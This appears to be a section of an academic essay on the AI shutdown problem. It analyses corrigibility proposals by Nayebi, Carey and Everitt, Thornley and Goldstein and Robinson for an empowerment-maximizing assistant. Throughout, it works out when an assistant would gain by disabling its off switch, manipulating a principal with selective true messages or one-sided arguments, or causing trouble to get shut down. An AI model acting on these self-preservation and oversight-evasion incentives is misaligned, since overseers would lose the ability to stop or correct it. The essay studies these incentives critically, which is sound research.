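### Five ranked parts

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) ranks four safety objectives above the task. It uses a version of the partially observable off-switch game in which the assistant can also send messages to the human. The table adapts this ranking to an empowering assistant by putting empowerment, measured in bits, in the lowest place. The weights are example values that meet Nayebi's conditions (own calculation).

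| Part | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off | 1,000 |
| Switch access | 0 if the switch is as likely to work as before, down to −1 if not | 600 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every statement is true, −1 otherwise | 500 |
| Low impact | 0 if a set of other goals is as attainable as before, down to −1 if not | 400 |
| Task | The principal's power in bits, up to a cap of 10 | 1 |

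Nayebi calls this ranking lexicographic, but the assistant actually maximizes a weighted sum. The weights have to be far enough apart that the lower parts can't outweigh a higher one. If α₁ to α₅ are the weights, B is the cap on the task score and c is the smallest possible impact penalty above zero, the conditions are

α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅

α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅

α₄ > 2Bα₅/c

The table's weights meet them with B = 10 and c = 0.1. In the running example, disabling the switch and acting gains 4 points for the principal's extra power and loses 2,000 for deference. Even a jump from 0 bits to the cap would add only 10 points, so no increase in bits can make resistance worthwhile within a single step. The cap is necessary because, without it, a large enough increase could outweigh the loss for deference.

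Nayebi proves that under these conditions the best policy in a one-round game always waits for approval, leaves the switch working, tells the truth and minimizes its impact. Within those limits, it does as well as it can on the task. Unlike earlier results on the off-switch game, the proof doesn't require the human to be rational or well informed. In the file-deletion example, an assistant that always waits and truthfully says which type of code it has gives the human an average of 2, compared with 1.75 when it sometimes acted without asking (own calculation).

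The theorem guarantees that the assistant defers, but it doesn't guarantee good results. Nayebi gives the example of a human who approves everything. If acting is worth −2 to them and shutdown −1, a perfectly deferential assistant does harm every time. A truthful assistant can also be selective about which true messages it sends. Suppose the principal would approve after one true message 60% of the time and after another 90% of the time. If the assistant scores 6 bits after approval and 2 after refusal, the expected scores are 4.4 and 5.6 (own calculation), so it sends the second message even if the first would have been more informative.

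The low-impact part can also leave the assistant idle. With the weights above, the smallest impact penalty is 40 points, more than the maximum score for the task. The assistant won't propose unlocking a door if that changes any goal on the list, even if unlocking it would raise the principal's power from 2 bits to 6. The designer has to leave the changes the principal needs off the list.

### Errors and longer horizons

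Nayebi also bounds what happens if the assistant has learned its objective imperfectly. The chance of a safety failure in one round is at most

(planning error + 4 × scoring error) × (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃)

where the Δs are the margins by which the weights meet the three conditions. For the weights in the table, the second factor is about 0.053. To guarantee a failure rate below 1% with perfect planning, the scoring error must stay below about 0.047 points on a scale that reaches 2,510 (own calculation). The paper's abstract describes this error as a mean-squared error, but the theorem requires the limit to hold in every possible situation. A learned score that is accurate on average could still be badly wrong in the rare situation where someone reaches for the switch.

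The guarantee is much weaker over many steps, because each margin must exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M is the largest possible score in one step and γ is the discount factor. With the example weights and γ = 0.99, the margins are 580, 580 and 20, while the required margin is about 497,000. Larger weights widen the gap at this γ, because each extra point of deference weight raises its margin by 2 and the requirement by 198 (own calculation). Nayebi acknowledges that larger weights alone can meet the conditions only when γ is small, below 1/3 at best. At γ = 1/3, power ten steps ahead counts for about 1/59,000 as much as power now.

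For higher values of γ, Nayebi suggests clipping the reward, or limiting its size. Applying the same limit to every step can't satisfy the condition when γ is 1/2 or more, because two scores in one step could differ by at most twice the limit, while the discounted total of all later scores could differ by at least that much. The designer would have to limit later rewards more tightly than present ones, which is another way of making the assistant short-sighted (own calculation).

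This gap in the proof reflects a real incentive to disable the off switch. The assistant earns 1,000 points for deference, its highest-ranked rule, at each step in which it waits, and by Nayebi's definition it seems to earn none once it is off. Disabling the switch breaks that rule, but the assistant loses at most 3,000 points, and only once. If asking for approval still counts as deference afterwards, the assistant scores higher by disabling the switch whenever it expects the chance of a permanent shutdown to exceed about 1 in 3,100 per step (own calculation).

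The designer could give the assistant the full deference reward after shutdown. The assistant would then lose only the 4 bits per step, or 396 in total, which is less than the penalty for disabling the switch. But at γ = 0.999 the loss is 3,996, and the penalty is again too small to deter the assistant from disabling the switch (own calculation). Ranking actions first by obedience at the present step avoids this problem, because the assistant never weighs the sum of later rewards against obedience.

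Nayebi's proposal has not yet been tested in a trained system, though the paper suggests ways to estimate each part in a language model. The proposal also assumes that nobody changes the assistant's objective. Nayebi proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent, such as one that an attacker has modified, will ever break the rules, but checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

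### Obedience as a constraint

Carey and Everitt's algorithm uses no weights. It lets an assistant maximize any reward, but only among policies that satisfy shutdown instructability. This standard requires obedience, vigilance, and a condition they call caution, which means that shutting the assistant down never leaves the human below a neutral level of utility. Carey and Everitt prove that the three conditions together guarantee the human at least neutral utility on average.

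When empowerment is the reward, disabling the switch still violates obedience, so the assistant rejects that option without weighing the 4 bits of empowerment. Caution also limits how dependent the principal can become on the assistant. If the neutral level is the principal's original 2 bits, the assistant may not let them forget so much that shutdown would leave them with 0.

Vigilance and caution refer to the human's true utility, but the empowering assistant was supposed to work without knowing it. Carey and Everitt concede that a designer who knew this utility could simply have the assistant maximize it. Replacing utility with bits of empowerment would keep the assistant goal-agnostic but weaken the guarantee. The assistant would have to make sure that the principal asks for shutdown when its help reduces their power. But it would be free to talk them out of a shutdown they wanted for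 privacy, since that shutdown would reduce their empowerment by 4 bits.

Even with the true utility, the standard permits some manipulation. Carey and Everitt describe an agent that cures cancer while manipulating its user into giving it more computing power. A vigilant user might still let it continue because the benefit outweighs the harm.

An assistant can obey a shutdown command without knowing anyone's values, but it does need to know what shutting down means. Cutting the power is enough for a simple robot, but it could be dangerous if the system runs an electricity network, and useless if the system has handed its work to other agents.

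### No preference about when to stop

All the rules that rank or require obedience make the assistant care about tampering with the switch. Thornley's proposal instead targets the preference for staying on, which leads to resistance in his theorem. Thorstad explains that the theorem also covers a preference for being shut down, which leads an agent to try to get the switch pressed.

Thornley proposes building agents that have neither preference. They prefer one outcome to another only if they would run for the same length of time in both. This is different from indifference. Suppose an assistant is indifferent between running with the principal at 6 bits and shutting down with the principal at 2. If the first figure rose to 6.1, the assistant would prefer to keep running. An assistant with incomplete preferences would still have no preference between the two, although it prefers 6.1 bits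 to 6 when the running time is the same.

Such an agent should also not give up any empowerment merely to change how long it is likely to run. In the running example, suppose the switch adds 1 bit to the principal's empowerment, so that the principal has 7 bits per step with the switch working and 6 without it, however long the assistant runs. Disabling the switch would make a longer run more likely but reduce the principal's empowerment by 1 bit per step, so the assistant leaves it alone, however often it expects the principal to press it (own calculation).

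The rule prevents tampering only if tampering would reduce the principal's power. If the switch adds nothing to that power and disabling it takes nothing away, the assistant may disable it at random. If the switch slightly lowers the principal's power, as an extra option can under Heitzig and Potham's measure, the assistant has a reason to remove it however long it will run. Having no preference about how long it runs could also make the assistant careless about its own survival. If the designer counts a flat battery as a shutdown, the assistant won't give up even 0.01 bits of the principal's power to recharge.

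### Making shutdown the goal

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) goes further and proposes giving an AI system only one final goal, to be shut down. The designers block the system's access to its off button until it has done something useful. For example, they might lock the button in a safe protected by codes and give the system access once it completes certain tasks. The goal also works as a tripwire for dangerous abilities, because a system that learned to hack would open the safe and turn itself off.

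*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* develops a version in which the system's main goal is to shut down and its secondary goal is to help. The system works inside a weak sandbox, a restricted computing environment, with the shutdown button just outside. A stronger sandbox surrounds both. Any ability that would worry the designers should also be enough for the system to escape the weak sandbox and reach the button.

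An assistant with empowerment as its secondary goal would raise the principal's power to 6 bits while it couldn't reach the button. It would never resist shutdown, because being off outranks any number of bits. But the same ranking removes the protection that empowerment gave the principal. If the assistant could get itself switched off by reducing the principal's power from 6 bits to 0, the loss wouldn't count against the plan.

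Soares and colleagues objected that any agent that values shutdown too highly may cause trouble to get itself shut down. Its incentive to do so depends on how soon good behaviour would lead to shutdown. Suppose the assistant is certain to be shut down after 100 steps of useful work, while causing trouble either gets the button pressed at the next step or never does. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the assistant prefers causing trouble if it has more than about a 37% chance of working (own calculation).

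Goldstein and Robinson argue that the problem is not so serious, because people who notice a system trying to disempower them to reach its goal can let it shut down immediately. Shutting it down may end the danger in that case, but it also achieves the system's goal, so later systems would have reason to expect threats to work.

Dependence is another worry. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* describes a system that fails to reach its shutdown button for years while people come to rely on it, and then succeeds. A principal who had forgotten how to manage alone would drop from 6 bits of empowerment to 0, even though no one chose this. The designers might also respond to each shutdown by making the button harder to reach, until the safeguard no longer worked.

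An informal proof in the same paper depends on four assumptions. Every dangerous set of abilities must come after a weaker set that is enough to reach the button. Developers must test a system with abilities between the two, that system must press the button at once, and the developers must then stop building stronger systems. Commercial pressure makes the last assumption the hardest to rely on.

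### What is left for empowerment to do

Part of the appeal of empowerment was that safety might follow from the objective itself. But once a separate rule protects the switch, a designer could replace empowerment as the lowest-priority objective with an inferred reward, or even with fetching coffee, and the rule would protect the switch in the same way.

A defender of empowerment can reply that the assistant still needs something useful to do between shutdowns, and that empowerment provides it without requiring a guess about what the principal wants. Du and colleagues' simulation showed how much avoiding that guess can help when a list of possible goals is long or wrong. Obedience, switch access and truthfulness don't require a model of the principal's goals either, so an assistant can combine them with empowerment and still need to recognize only one wish, the wish to turn it off.

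The rule also repairs a fault in empowerment, because a principal stuck with the useless toggle board could press the switch and the assistant would shut down. But a working switch also limits the harm from mistakes in inferred rewards, since the principal can stop an assistant that has misread what the principal wants. This weakens the case for maximizing empowerment instead of inferring rewards. Empowerment still has an advantage where harm happens before anyone can react, because an assistant that estimates empowerment accurately avoids closing off the principal's options.

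The assistant also keeps an incentive to stay on under this rule. Soares and colleagues compare adding penalties to a badly designed agent with fitting a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. Ranking obedience strictly first partly answers this objection, because the assistant then has no wish to disobey. But it still gains 4 bits per step if it can stay on in a way the rule doesn't cover, such as by making an honest but one-sided argument against pressing the switch. This incentive is weaker for a task that ends, like fetching coffee, than for one that continues as long as the principal has options to protect.

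Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax" by making systems perform worse. The size of that tax depends on the job. Ellis and colleagues' coding assistant already offers suggestions that the programmer can accept or ignore, so a rule that it must wait for approval would barely affect its performance. The same rule would slow down a robot that clears a path through a crowded hallway, because it would have to stop and ask before moving each box.
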